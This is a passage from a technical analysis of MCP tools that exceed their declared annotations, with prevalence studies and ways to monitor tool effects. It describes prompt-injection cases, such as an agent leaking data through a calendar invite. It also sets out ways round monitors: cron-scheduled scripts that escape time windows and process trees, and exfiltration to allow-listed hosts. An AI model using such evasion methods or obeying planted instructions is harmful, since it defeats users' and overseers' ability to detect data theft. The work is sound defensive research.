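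Owiredu-Ashley had three language models grade 188 of the runs. Their grades agreed closely (Krippendorff's α of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the models wouldn't have caught this either, because they were given only the tools' names, a summary of the arguments and whether each call succeeded.

One experiment shows how an unwatched tool can undo a defence. It removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from those available to GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. The measured success rate of attacks fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 runs, the agent created a calendar event and invited the attacker's address, which sent the message to the attacker. The benchmark missed this because it checked only for an email. The calendar tool was working as intended, but a defender who watched only the email tool would have missed it too.

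The study doesn't establish how common such outcomes are. It covers one set of tools and one family of attacks, and the other three models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, never carried out the attacker's instructions. Better models may make planted instructions less dangerous, but they offer less protection against a mislabelled tool, because code that deletes a file during an ordinary search can do so even if the model never obeys an attacker.

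### Reading can leak secrets

A read-only label can be true and still allow serious harm. A web search tool changes nothing, so its author can correctly declare it read-only and open-world. But the agent writes the query, and if the query contains a password, the search service receives that password. The test for a read-only tool in OpenAI's guide is `readOnlyHint`, with no mention of `openWorldHint`, so ChatGPT would presumably run this search without asking the user.

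This shows that reading can be harmful, which counts against fixing every reading tool at L0. Keeping secrets depends mainly on whether a tool contacts other machines, which `readOnlyHint` doesn't address. The distinction between reading and writing still matters because writing can alter or destroy data. An accurate label is also useful on a dangerous tool. A client that knows the search tool reaches the outside world can refuse to call it after the agent has opened private notes, but the label on `check_links` gives the client no reason to refuse.

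### Confirmations as friction

The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. If these developers would have turned the prompts off anyway, they lose no protection when a label removes one.

Approval prompts are also weaker protection than they seem, because they show the agent's request but can't show what the tool's code will do. A user asked to approve a search of their notes for "budget" would almost certainly agree, without knowing whether the tool also uploads the notes. The maintainers add that no client shows the annotations in these prompts, so the user can't compare the request with the declaration. A prompt helps mainly when the arguments look wrong, as with a database query that deletes a table.

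So the missing prompt probably accounts for less of the damage than the comparison with the accelerator suggests. But a false label also misleads people before any call, when they decide which servers to install and which tools an agent may use unattended. Some users do want to make that choice. The maintainers say about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, and they report that companies want more annotations than exist now.

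How much a sandbox reduces the harm depends on how strict its limits are. If it blocks all network access, the new version of `check_links` can't visit the attacker's address, regardless of its label. If the developer has opened the network because another tool in the same sandbox needs the web, `check_links` can visit the address. A sandbox on the user's machine also doesn't restrict what a remote server does with the data it receives.

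## How often do tools do more than they declare?

A tool can exceed its declaration only if it has one, so an estimate has to start with how many tools declare anything. Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations on the remote servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, as it stood on 27 July 2026. The registry listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. The researchers requested the tool lists of these remote servers but did not call any of the tools. They received 98,291 tool definitions from 4,838 servers, and most of the others failed to connect.

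One publisher supplied 44,227 of these tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. Removing that publisher changes most of the results.

| Share of tools with | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher (54,064 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| the combination read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
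| a read-only label and any value for `destructiveHint` | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| a label that admits destructive changes | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column better reflects what ordinary authors do. Roughly 35,000 of the largest publisher's tools carry the same combination of hints, which Trofimov and Novikov describe as its template. Hints from a template may be accurate, but the publisher may not have considered whether they fit each tool.

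A monitor that relies only on annotations can't detect escalation in the 26.0% of tools that have no hints, because they have no declared limits to exceed. That share rises to 47.2% when the largest publisher is excluded. The open-world label already covers network access, so a tool labelled read-only and open-world could send a user's notes to a stranger without escalating.

At least 26.0% of the tools outside the largest publisher are labelled read-only, which is about 14,000 tools. A single recorded write by any of them would contradict its label. But they run remotely, so the writes would happen on machines the user can't observe.

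### A random draw of local servers

The census left out servers that users install on their own computers, which those users can observe. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 of the registry's 7,258 active npm servers that run locally, and started each one once without repairing it or supplying credentials. The 195 servers that completed the opening exchange with the client offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

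Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Because no server had annotations on only some of its tools, the precision of the result depends on the number of servers, not on the much larger number of tools. The share of servers with no annotations was 63%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Afsar had earlier run the same program on 24 well-known servers chosen by hand. Sixteen started, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. Studies of popular or reference servers will therefore tend to overstate how much tools declare. The random sample is also limited, because it covered only local npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August 2026, and more than half of those drawn didn't start.

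### How DCIChecker compares a description with code

A tool without annotations usually still has a description. If the description is "search local files by name", a user will expect the tool only to read files. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DCIChecker, a program that compares a tool's name, input schema and description with its source code. It doesn't check annotations, so the results don't show how often `readOnlyHint` is wrong.

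Shi and colleagues define an inconsistency formally. Φ stands for what a tool is for, and Ψ for the effects that running it has on its environment. Each has a claimed version, taken from the text, and an actual version, taken from the code. A tool is inconsistent if

`(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)`

The functions have to match exactly, so a tool fails if it does less than it promises, but its effects only have to stay within what the text discloses. The effects condition has the same form as the escalation test, O ⊈ D, except that Ψ_act comes from reading code and O comes from recording what the tool did when it ran.

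The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven types and illustrate most of them with the file-search tool. The last column below shows how the four action classes apply to their examples.

| Type | Example | Undeclared action class |
|---|---|---|
| undeclared function | the tool also searches cloud storage | network |
| overclaimed function | the text promises a cloud search, but the tool searches only local files | none |
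| misclaimed function | the tool deletes the file | write |
| ambiguous function | the text is only "process local files" | unclear |
| excessive resource use | the tool first indexes the whole disk | write, if it saves the index |
| state mutation | the tool changes the folder's permissions | write |
| data leakage | the tool uploads the search query | network |

Shi and colleagues call the last three types undeclared side effects and the first four mismatched functionality. Escalation can occur in either group. A search tool that deletes files clearly escalates from read to write, but it counts as a misclaimed function because deletion is all the tool does.

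DCIChecker first has to find the code that belongs to each tool. It searches a Python project for the four common ways of registering a tool, then collects a "code bundle" with three parts:

- the function that runs when a client calls the tool
- the project's own helper functions that this function calls, directly or through other helpers, to a depth of three
- calls to sensitive operations, such as sending a web request or starting a program, with their arguments where these are fixed in the code

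The depth limit cuts off little of a project's own code. Among the calls that remained at the third level, only 4.7% led to further functions in the same project, while 43.3% led to outside packages, whose code the bundle doesn't contain. If a crash-reporting library connects to its maker's servers, the model that judges the tool may be given the library's name but not the code that makes the connection. A poisoned dependency like the litellm release would be even harder to spot, because the project's own code would look the same as before.

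A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the bundle. Shi and colleagues found that the wording of the question affects the answer, so they use a direct prompt that tells the model to look for evidence that the pair is consistent and a reverse prompt that tells it to look for evidence of inconsistency. Both prompts list the seven types and define state mutation as "Permanent state alteration (writes) when description implies read-only". DCIChecker accepts the two answers if they agree, including on the type. Otherwise, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and tells it to resolve the disagreement.

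Prompt wording had a large effect. The researchers also labelled 400 real tools by hand and judged 197 to be inconsistent. The published precision and recall imply that the model flagged 97 of the 400 with the direct prompt alone and 250 with the reverse prompt alone, so the arbitration step strongly affects the final count. Its prompt tells the model to separate significant violations from trivial ones, so the model could excuse a small cache file that an operating system would record as a write.

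### From 11.2% inconsistent to 2.8% with undeclared side effects

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers from several MCP marketplaces. It extracted 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a usable description and code. It judged 1,907 of these inconsistent, or 11.2%. (The paper's headline figure of 9.93% uses all 19,200 tools as the denominator, including 2,170 that had no description to contradict.)

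Most of these tools are not cases of escalation. The most common fault, at 35.4%, was overclaiming, where a description advertises something the code doesn't do. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8%, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of those audited.

The 2.8% is only a rough proxy for the share of tools that exceed their declared class. It includes excessive resource use, though heavy processor use alone doesn't change a tool's class. It also leaves out misclaimed and undeclared functions, some of which do add a class. Shi and colleagues counted each tool only once, under its main fault, so they may have counted a tool with an undeclared side effect under mismatched functionality instead.

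The researchers assign one of the real tools they describe to both overclaiming and data leakage. Its description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR is software that turns images of text into text), but its code uploads the PDF to an outside service. A user with a confidential contract might choose this tool because "local" suggests that the file stays on the computer. In the terms used here, the tool declares no network access but uses the network.

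The other tool sends a document to a service called Unstructured and, according to its description, returns the text. It also saves an intermediate file to disk on every call, which is an undeclared write. Shi and colleagues classify this as excessive resource use because the files can pile up, so dropping the whole resource category from the 2.8% would remove some real escalations.

Other cases are serious but would pass a check of action classes. A tool described as echoing a message added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply, but a read-only tool is allowed to read data and return text. Another tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order without asking. Skipping the approval did not change its action class.

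The faults were also concentrated. 775 servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60% of all cases. A user's exposure depends heavily on which servers they install, so multiplying 2.8% by the number of tools in a session would estimate it poorly.

### Why the 97.46% recall is too high

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker has a recall of 97.46% on real tools, meaning that it finds that share of the truly inconsistent ones. The figure comes from 400 tools checked by hand, half of which DCIChecker had flagged and half of which it had passed. Two of the researchers checked each tool, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the 200 flagged tools and 5 missed cases among the 200 passed ones, so DCIChecker caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample.

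In the full set, DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. The sample gives passed tools far too little weight, and every missed case is among them. The correction applies each error rate to the group it came from:

1. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools. If 4% of these are false alarms (8 of 200), about 1,831 are truly inconsistent.
2. It passed 17,030 − 1,907 = 15,123 tools. If 2.5% of these are missed cases (5 of 200), it missed about 378.
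3. The total number of inconsistent tools is then about 1,831 + 378 = 2,209.
4. Recall is 1,831 ÷ 2,209, or about 83%.
5. Prevalence is 2,209 ÷ 17,030, or about 13%, instead of the reported 11.2%.

These estimates depend on five missed cases in a sample of 200. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, or roughly 120 to 870 missed tools. Recall could therefore be between 68% and 94%, and prevalence between 11% and 16%. The uncertainty about false alarms matters much less because it applies to a smaller group.

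The reported precision of 96% (the share of flagged tools that are truly inconsistent) needs no such correction because it depends only on the flagged half. The 2.8% for side effects can't be corrected this way because the published error counts aren't broken down by type.

The researchers also tested DCIChecker on 280 faults they created, 40 of each type. It found 263, including 39 of the 40 state mutations and all 40 data leaks. A language model drafted these faults to fit the same seven definitions that DCIChecker's prompts contain, so they may be easier to recognise than those that real developers introduce.

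### MCPDiff and the 13% of servers

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier program, MCPDiff, on 10,240 MCP servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of them. DCIChecker's corrected prevalence is also about 13%, but that is a share of tools, not servers, so the match is a coincidence. Counted by server, DCIChecker found inconsistencies in 35%.

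MCPDiff traces which functions in a project call each other, and a language model summarises what each chain of calls does. The model also summarises the project's README and its manifest, a file of basic facts about the package. MCPDiff converts both sets of summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It uses these vectors to calculate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

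| Coverage | Servers |
|---|---|
| complete | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| below 40% | 314 |

The 13% is the sum of the last two rows. MCPDiff ignores overclaiming, so it is more relevant to escalation than DCIChecker's overall total. But it measures all undocumented functions, so a second, undocumented way to search notes lowers a server's score just as an undocumented way to delete them does.

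A README is also different from a tool definition. Li and colleagues describe a server, `zerops-mcp`, that is documented as having read-only access to GitHub, although its code contains an `updateUser` function that changes user information. This is the closest case in their study to a tool that is described as read-only but can write. But an agent can only call the function if the server offers it as a tool, and MCPDiff doesn't establish whether it does. They also criticise a trading server for leaving `submit_order` and `cancel_order` out of its documentation. If those are tools, every client still receives their names in the tool list.

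More popular projects didn't have more complete documentation. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, 53.5% had complete coverage, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. One possible reason is that larger projects contain more functions than a README can reasonably list. The worst mismatches were rarer among more popular projects, and none of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars had coverage below 40%.

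Shi and colleagues compared the two programs directly. They couldn't find a version of MCPDiff that would run in their setting, so they rebuilt it from the published description.

| Test | MCPDiff (rebuilt) | DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| created faults, all types | 112 of 280 | 263 of 280 |
| created faults, state mutation | 26 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| created faults, data leakage | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
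| created faults, excessive resource use | 2 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| real faults | 90 of 197 | 192 of 197 |

The test on real faults heavily favours DCIChecker, as 192 of its 197 faults were included because DCIChecker had already flagged them. The created faults are a fairer test, though they use DCIChecker's own definitions. MCPDiff does nearly as well as DCIChecker on data leaks but misses about a third of state mutations. Much of the overall gap comes from overclaiming, vague descriptions and resource use, which MCPDiff wasn't designed to find.

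Neither program determines whether a disclosed action is acceptable. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that a description can include preparing local files without specifying which folders the tool may open. Such a tool could read a folder of private keys and still match its description.

### False annotations on destructive tools

The nearest available figure for false annotations comes from *When Neither Side Confirms*, a study of confirmation prompts by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026). They used a set of rules to pick out tools that might be destructive from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry. They define a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models reviewed the code of 366 of these tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classified 269 as destructive.

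Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval unless a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive. After weighting the sample, they found that the destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of client-tool combinations, because it has one of those labels and its server doesn't ask the user either. The result was the same for every group of clients, so it is in effect the share of destructive tools that would run without approval. It rises to at least 10.6% when they include destructive tools that their rules had missed.

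Only part of the 5.4% is escalation between classes, because the figure combines tools falsely labelled read-only with tools that declare they write but set `destructiveHint` to false.

A client deciding whether to skip a prompt needs to know how often a read-only label is false. Yao and colleagues started from destructive tools, so their study doesn't provide that figure. In an invented example, a registry has 100 destructive tools and 400 tools labelled read-only, with 5 tools in both groups. The label is false for 5% of the destructive tools, but those tools account for only 1.25% of the read-only labels. The study would also miss a tool labelled read-only that makes small, reversible changes.

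### What tools could do in 2025

Before these comparisons existed, researchers measured only what servers could do. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive operations.

| Resource | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| network | 1,438 | 56% |
| system, such as starting programs or changing settings | 1,237 | 48% |
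| files | 613 | 24% |
| memory | 25 | 1% |

These categories mix the action classes. File use includes both reading and overwriting a file, and the system category includes both reading settings and starting programs. The researchers also didn't compare the calls with what the tools declared. A weather server has to contact a forecasting service, so its presence among the 1,438 is not evidence of a fault.

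Escalation is easy partly because about half of the servers already contained code that used the network or system resources. In such a project, a read-only tool may share a codebase with functions that start programs, and a developer can connect the two with a small edit. The study describes a blog-publishing server that runs Git commands and copies files without restriction, so a careless argument could affect much more than a blog post.

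### Mismatch at one moment

All of these figures measure how often a tool's code disagreed with its declaration when it was checked, not how often a tool that had kept to its declaration began to exceed it. A tool that has always uploaded PDFs counts the same as one that began last week. A tool that will begin next week counts as consistent, unless the code for it is already there and the model detects it.

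The comparisons also rely on source code instead of recorded effects. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of live servers, notes that source code doesn't show how a particular deployment is configured or which access limits it enforces. Code that tries to write to a database may fail because the database account lacks write permission. Researchers can also miss things a tool does if the running server uses a newer release than the one they read.

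Estimating how often tools begin to escalate would require observing the same tools repeatedly. Tool definitions, at least, change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise.

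## How is what a tool does compared with what it declared?

Source code shows what a tool could do, but finding out what it did on a particular call requires recording the call's effects. No recording point captures all of them.

### Five places to observe a call

The messages between client and server are the easiest to record, because the client already handles all of them. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that checks each call as the agent's software passes it to a tool. The system can read the tool's name, arguments and destination, and can still stop the call before it changes a file or sends data off the machine. If a tool can't describe its effects, the system rejects the call or records it as a violation.

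Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCPShield* that the messages don't show what the tool does between the request and the reply. The request may also differ from what runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that 10 of 22 MCP servers changed a call before carrying it out. One server that fetches web pages turned backslashes in an address into slashes. On Windows, a file server that received the file name `a:b` wrote to a hidden stream attached to the file `a`. Both servers reported success, and neither tool's description mentions the change. Logs can be incomplete too. The security company Origin notes that Claude's log gives the size of a tool's result in bytes but omits the result itself.

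System calls reveal much more. To open a file, start another program or connect to a host, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, a monitor can observe these calls with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Windows and macOS have equivalents. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF to watch a coding agent open files, start programs and make connections, which slowed the agent's work by an average of 2.9%. Such a record lacks context, so it can show a shell writing to a file but not whether the user asked for that.

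A simpler method is to compare the files before and after a call. Narajala and Habler (2025), in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend continuous checks of this kind on a server's own programs, settings and tool definitions. The comparison misses reads, which leave the contents unchanged, and files that the tool creates and deletes between two checks. It also doesn't identify which program made a change.

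A monitor also needs to watch child processes, because a tool can start another program that does the writing. A monitor that watches only the server's process would record that the program started but miss what it did. AgentSight links each new process to its parent, building a tree of the agent's activity. A tool can still avoid this tracking by passing work to a program that was already running, such as a database.

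A record of network connections shows which address the tool contacted, when, and how much data it sent, but encryption usually hides the content. AgentSight reads the agent's conversation with its model inside the encryption library, before the library encrypts it. The same method could work on a tool's traffic, but the monitor has to attach to whichever encryption library the tool uses.

The last place is the audit log of the service that the tool acts on, such as a ticket system or a cloud database. This log can show that a record changed even when the tool's machine shows only an encrypted connection. It contains nothing about the user's files, and many services log changes more fully than reads. If the agent uses the user's password, the log attributes the agent's changes to the user. Giving the agent its own identity solves this. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool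 use*, administrators can write access rules based on the agent's identity and the type of tool.

### From low-level event to action class

A monitor has to translate each event into an action class before it can compare a recording with a declaration. This table maps events to action classes for a tool running on Linux.

| Event on the tool's machine | Typical system call | Action class |
|---|---|---|
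| opening a file only to read it | `openat` with read access | read |
| creating a file, or opening one for writing | `openat` with write access | write |
| deleting or renaming a file | `unlinkat`, `renameat2` | write |
| changing a file's permissions | `fchmodat` | write |
| starting a program or a shell | `execve` | execute |
| connecting to another machine | `connect` with an outside address | network |
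| accepting a connection from another machine | `accept4` | network |
| connecting to a program on the same machine | `connect` with a local address | none by itself |

The table leaves out the `write` system call. A local MCP server normally replies to the client by writing text to its standard output, so a monitor that counted every `write` would flag every tool, even one that adds two numbers. Counting files opened for writing avoids this problem, although a tool may open a file for writing without changing it.

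The last row has no class because no other machine is involved, but a monitor should still record it, since the program at the other end may write files or use the network for the tool. Looking up a host's name is another borderline event, because the lookup usually contacts a name server even if the tool never connects to the host.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a program that performs a similar translation. It runs a server in an isolated container, sends hostile arguments to its tools, and sorts the recorded events into command execution, file access and network connections. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, this method flagged all nine, while the program's source-code scan flagged only two because it couldn't analyse the other seven, which were written in JavaScript. Recording events works with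 any programming language, but it requires Linux and a container with elevated privileges.

Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from a deceptive name to outdated packages. One likely reason is that the monitor mostly recorded what all such servers do when they start, such as loading libraries. Start-up events matter, as the poisoned litellm release showed, but they are little help in judging any one tool. A monitor should therefore record server start-up separately from tool calls.

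### The rule: declared, baseline and observed

The comparison uses the declared class D, the observed class O of the current call, and a third set, B, for the baseline, here the classes that earlier calls have shown. Every class in O falls into one of four cells:

| | In B (seen before) | Not in B (new) |
|---|---|---|
| **In D (declared)** | normal | first use of an admitted power |
| **Not in D (undeclared)** | long-standing false label | new escalation |

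A call shows new escalation when at least one observed class is in neither the declaration nor the baseline, or O \ (D ∪ B) ≠ ∅.

A normal effect needs only a log entry.

A tool's first use of an action class it declared is usually harmless. If a tool declares {read, network} and first connects to a host after a month, the user has already accepted that possibility, and a notice is enough. A tool without annotations counts as declaring all four action classes, so a first use is the only event that can trigger a warning under the rule. The client should therefore ask the user before continuing, especially just after an update.

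This cell would be more informative if tools declared what each call does. A Model Context Protocol interest group plans to discuss whether annotations belong on a tool's responses as well as its definition. With response annotations, `execute_sql` could declare a read on one call and a write on the next. A monitor would still have to check these annotations, because the server would supply them.

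If a tool's label has long been false, the effect isn't new, and stopping the tool mid-task gains little. But the client should stop relying on the label and restore the confirmation prompts it had removed. Someone should also check what the tool has changed since the user installed it.

New escalation calls for the strongest response. The client should block the effect if it still can, suspend the tool, and save the recording with the package version and file hashes. When a tool departs from its declaration, Shi and colleagues recommend that clients disable it, rank it lower or switch to a safer alternative, rather than silently continue to call it.

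A class should enter B only after a person has reviewed it. If the monitor added every new class automatically, it would treat a new escalation on one call as a long-standing false label on the next, and its response would weaken although nobody had looked at the tool. B is empty on a tool's first call, so a label that was false from the start shows up as new escalation. That is reasonable because the tool has no record to justify a milder response.

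*EvoUndo* (2026) applies a similar test, without a baseline, to agents that modify their own supporting software. The system compares snapshots from before and after a modification, adds any effects found in an execution trace, and rejects the modification if any observed effect is missing from its declared contract. It caught the undeclared effect in all 300 trials with deliberately incomplete contracts and raised no false alarms in 300 trials with complete ones. These results cover only the state that the system models, which excludes outside processes and some network activity, where a tool that starts a shell and contacts an unfamiliar host may do most of its damage.

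In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared declared and observed network use in 33 repositories of real MCP servers. They inferred the declared use from tool names, descriptions and schemas, then called some of the tools and recorded any sign of network use.

| | Network use observed | Not observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 |
| Not declared | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories in the top right are not a concern, since a tool may declare more than it does in a short test. The four in the bottom left are the possible escalations. They are 29% of the 14 repositories that declared no network use, but that percentage is very rough. It could be too high because the researchers' program may have misread some descriptions, or too low because the program made only a few cautious calls. In one case, a desktop configuration tool tried to reach an outside host that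 supports a browser. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether these four had always used the network or had just begun to.

### A note-search tool over 201 calls

The invented tool `search_notes` declares itself read-only and closed to the outside world, so D = {read}. For 200 calls, it reads the user's notes and writes an index to a cache file to speed up later searches. The monitor's owner has seen the cache and accepted it, so B = {read, write}. After an update, on call 201, the tool starts a shell that connects to a host no earlier call contacted.

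| Calls | Event | Class | In D? | In B? | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–201 | opens notes for reading | read | yes | yes, once reviewed | normal |
| 1–201 | opens the cache file for writing | write | no | yes, once reviewed | long-standing false label |
| 201 | starts a shell | execute | no | no | new escalation |
| 201 | connects to an unknown host | network | no | no | new escalation |

The client's log entry for call 201 looks normal, with the usual tool name, a search phrase and a list of matching notes. The kernel's record shows the shell starting under the server's process and the connection under the shell's, so a monitor that follows child processes can trace both to the server. A monitor that watches only the server's own process would catch the shell but miss the connection.

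The cache write is harmless but harder to handle, because the protocol's schema does not specify whether a tool's own cache is part of its environment. Whoever runs the monitor has to decide, and that decision affects what the monitor can detect later.

Suppose the update had made the tool overwrite the user's notes instead of starting a shell. Overwriting a note is a write, and B already contains write because of the cache. The rule would therefore classify the overwriting as a long-standing false label, the same cell as the cache, and trigger only a mild response. Because the owner accepted the cache into the baseline, the monitor would miss the most important change a read-only tool can make.

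A strict rule avoids this by treating any write as a violation of the declaration. `search_notes` would then lose its read-only label because it writes an index, and the user would have to confirm every search. Many users would probably turn such a monitor off.

The better choice is to exempt one named location. If the monitor ignores writes to the tool's own cache folder, B stays at {read}, and overwriting a note counts as new escalation. One real server already documents its label this way. CodeClone's *MCP Security, Determinism, and Tests* describes a code-analysis server as read-only because the server never changes the source code, the stored baseline, the cache or the main reports, then lists what it may still write, including a temporary registry in its own folder and optional audit databases. A monitor could exempt that folder directly.

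A malicious tool could abuse an exemption for its cache folder. It could copy private notes there for another program to collect, or replace the cache file with a link to one of the user's files, so that a permitted write changes that file instead. The monitor should therefore check the file's real location instead of the path the tool supplied, and treat any program that reads another tool's cache as suspicious.

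### What 200 clean calls prove

Two hundred calls without a shell or an outside connection may sound reassuring. Suppose each call has the same probability p of showing an undeclared effect, and the calls are independent. The chance that all 200 are clean is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with this record at the 95% level makes that chance equal to 5%:

`(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149`

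The rule of three is a statistical shortcut that puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n clean trials. For the 200 clean calls here, that is 3/200, or 1.5% per call. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A bound of 1.5% is weak for a busy agent. At that rate, 500 calls would produce seven or eight undeclared effects on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 calls with no undeclared effects. The bound also covers only effects the monitor can record. If the monitor misses half of them at random, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 3%.

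The assumption that calls are independent is a much bigger problem. The calculation suits a fault that appears at random during ordinary use, such as a crash reporter that contacts its maker after one search in a hundred, but not behaviour that waits for a trigger. A tool programmed to attack on call 201 is certain to pass the first 200 calls, and so is a tool that does only what it declared. The clean record is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence about which tool the user has. The `productivity-suite` server that Fogel described waited for only three calls, but its author could have chosen any number.

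An update also invalidates the calculation, because the earlier calls tested code that no longer runs. A lack of variety in the arguments does too, because two hundred searches for ordinary words are very little evidence of how a tool will handle a crafted argument like the one that made `git_diff` overwrite files. Varying the arguments, date and settings during a trial is more useful than repeating the same call, although no trial can cover a trigger that the tester hasn't thought of.

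### Which tool caused the effect?

So far we have assumed that the monitor can match each action to a tool. If one server offers both `search_notes` and `edit_notes`, the kernel can identify the process that changed a file but not the tool, because both tools run in that process. This arrangement is normal. According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026), the client usually starts a local server once and keeps it running for the whole session, so a single process receives the data from every call.

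The monitor can assign everything that happens between a request and its reply to the tool named in the request. This works if the client makes one call at a time, but fails if two calls overlap or if a tool replies first and writes afterwards.

AgentSight addresses the related problem of linking the agent's actions to the model's instructions. It uses the process tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both the response and a later system call. In one test, it combined 521 raw events into 37 and so reconstructed an attack in which a planted instruction made the agent send out a file of user accounts.

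*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeats all of this. An agent writes a script and adds it to the schedule of cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to the attacker. By then the time window has closed, and the script runs as a child of cron, outside the agent's family tree. A note-search tool could do the same, and a monitor would record only a write to a schedule during the call.

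AgentLoupe deals with the delay by labelling everything the agent touches. When a labelled process writes a file, the file takes on the label, and any process that later opens or runs the file inherits it. Labels also pass to child processes and across network sockets. In the researchers' test, the script still had its label when cron ran it, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. AgentLoupe as a whole, including event recording, added 4.5% to 8% to the agent's time on three tasks.

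This method is promising for delayed effects, but it doesn't identify which tool caused them. A label marks a chain of activity that begins with a prompt, so several tools called for the same request could share a label. The evidence is also thin, because Bao and colleagues tested two attacks and did not measure how often labels spread too far or get lost.

If a monitor can't separate the effects of a server's tools, it can still check whether the server's effects as a whole stay within the classes that any of its tools declare. This check misses a tool that exceeds its own declaration but stays within another tool's. Because `edit_notes` declares write, for example, an undeclared write by `search_notes` raises no alarm. Server authors could prevent this by putting reading and writing tools on separate servers, and a careful user could test each tool alone before allowing it into a session.

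### Web requests and changes within a class

Many tools do nothing locally except send a web request, so a monitor can tell that they use the network but not whether they write. The request's HTTP method would be a clue, but encryption normally hides it from a monitor on the network. Even when visible, the method is weak evidence, because some websites, including Backpack, have deleted data in response to GET requests, and many services accept harmless searches by POST. MCP clients also send every call to a remote server by POST, whether the tool reads a file or deletes one.

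When a monitor can't tell whether a network request changed anything, it should record "network, possibly write" rather than guess. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends marking uncertain effects like this and combining several sources to resolve them. Code analysis shows what the tool could do, execution records show what it did, and the developer's description may explain what happens inside an outside service. If the user can read the service's audit log, that is the most direct way to settle whether a request changed anything.

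A tool can also cause harm without changing class, as with the blind copies in the Postmark case. *AgentTriage* (2026) sorts effects into five families: running code, writing files, sending data out, querying databases and calling privileged tools. It warns that an effect's family doesn't show whether the effect is harmful, since writing an authorised report and overwriting a protected file are in the same family.

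The remedy is a baseline with more detail than the four classes. Narajala and Habler recommend recording each tool's typical connections, service calls and data access, and alerting when these change significantly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests comparing descriptions of a tool's effects between versions, because a tool can add a new recipient without changing its interface. In the note-search example, a baseline that lists folders would reveal the first time the tool accesses a folder of private keys, even though opening a key is only a read.

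More detailed monitoring can produce too many alerts. A web search tool may contact a new host on every call, so people would soon ignore a monitor that flags each new host. Knowing the destination also doesn't reveal what a tool sends there. When Aun and colleagues tested a list of permitted hosts, it stopped all 71 attack variants that sent data to an unlisted host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one.

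### Remote servers

With a remote server, four of the five places to observe a call may be out of the client's reach. The client has the messages, but the files, processes and outgoing connections are under the server operator's control. *ToolContractGate* (2026) checks calls against stored definitions, but acknowledges that a tool can keep its name, input schema and read-only declaration while its code begins to write records. A call to such a tool can pass the check. Shen and colleagues add that MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool's behaviour hasn't changed since the user approved it.

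Users can see part of what a remote tool does if they control the data it acts on. Suppose a remote tool called `get_ticket` is declared as only reading support tickets. A user can compare a ticket's contents on the ticket system's own website before and after calling the tool. Checking the audit log may reveal the same changes with less work. Neither check shows whether the server's operator copied the ticket elsewhere. O is therefore a minimum for a remote tool, so an observed write disproves a read-only label, but finding no writes doesn't confirm it.

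### Guessing the class from a tool's name

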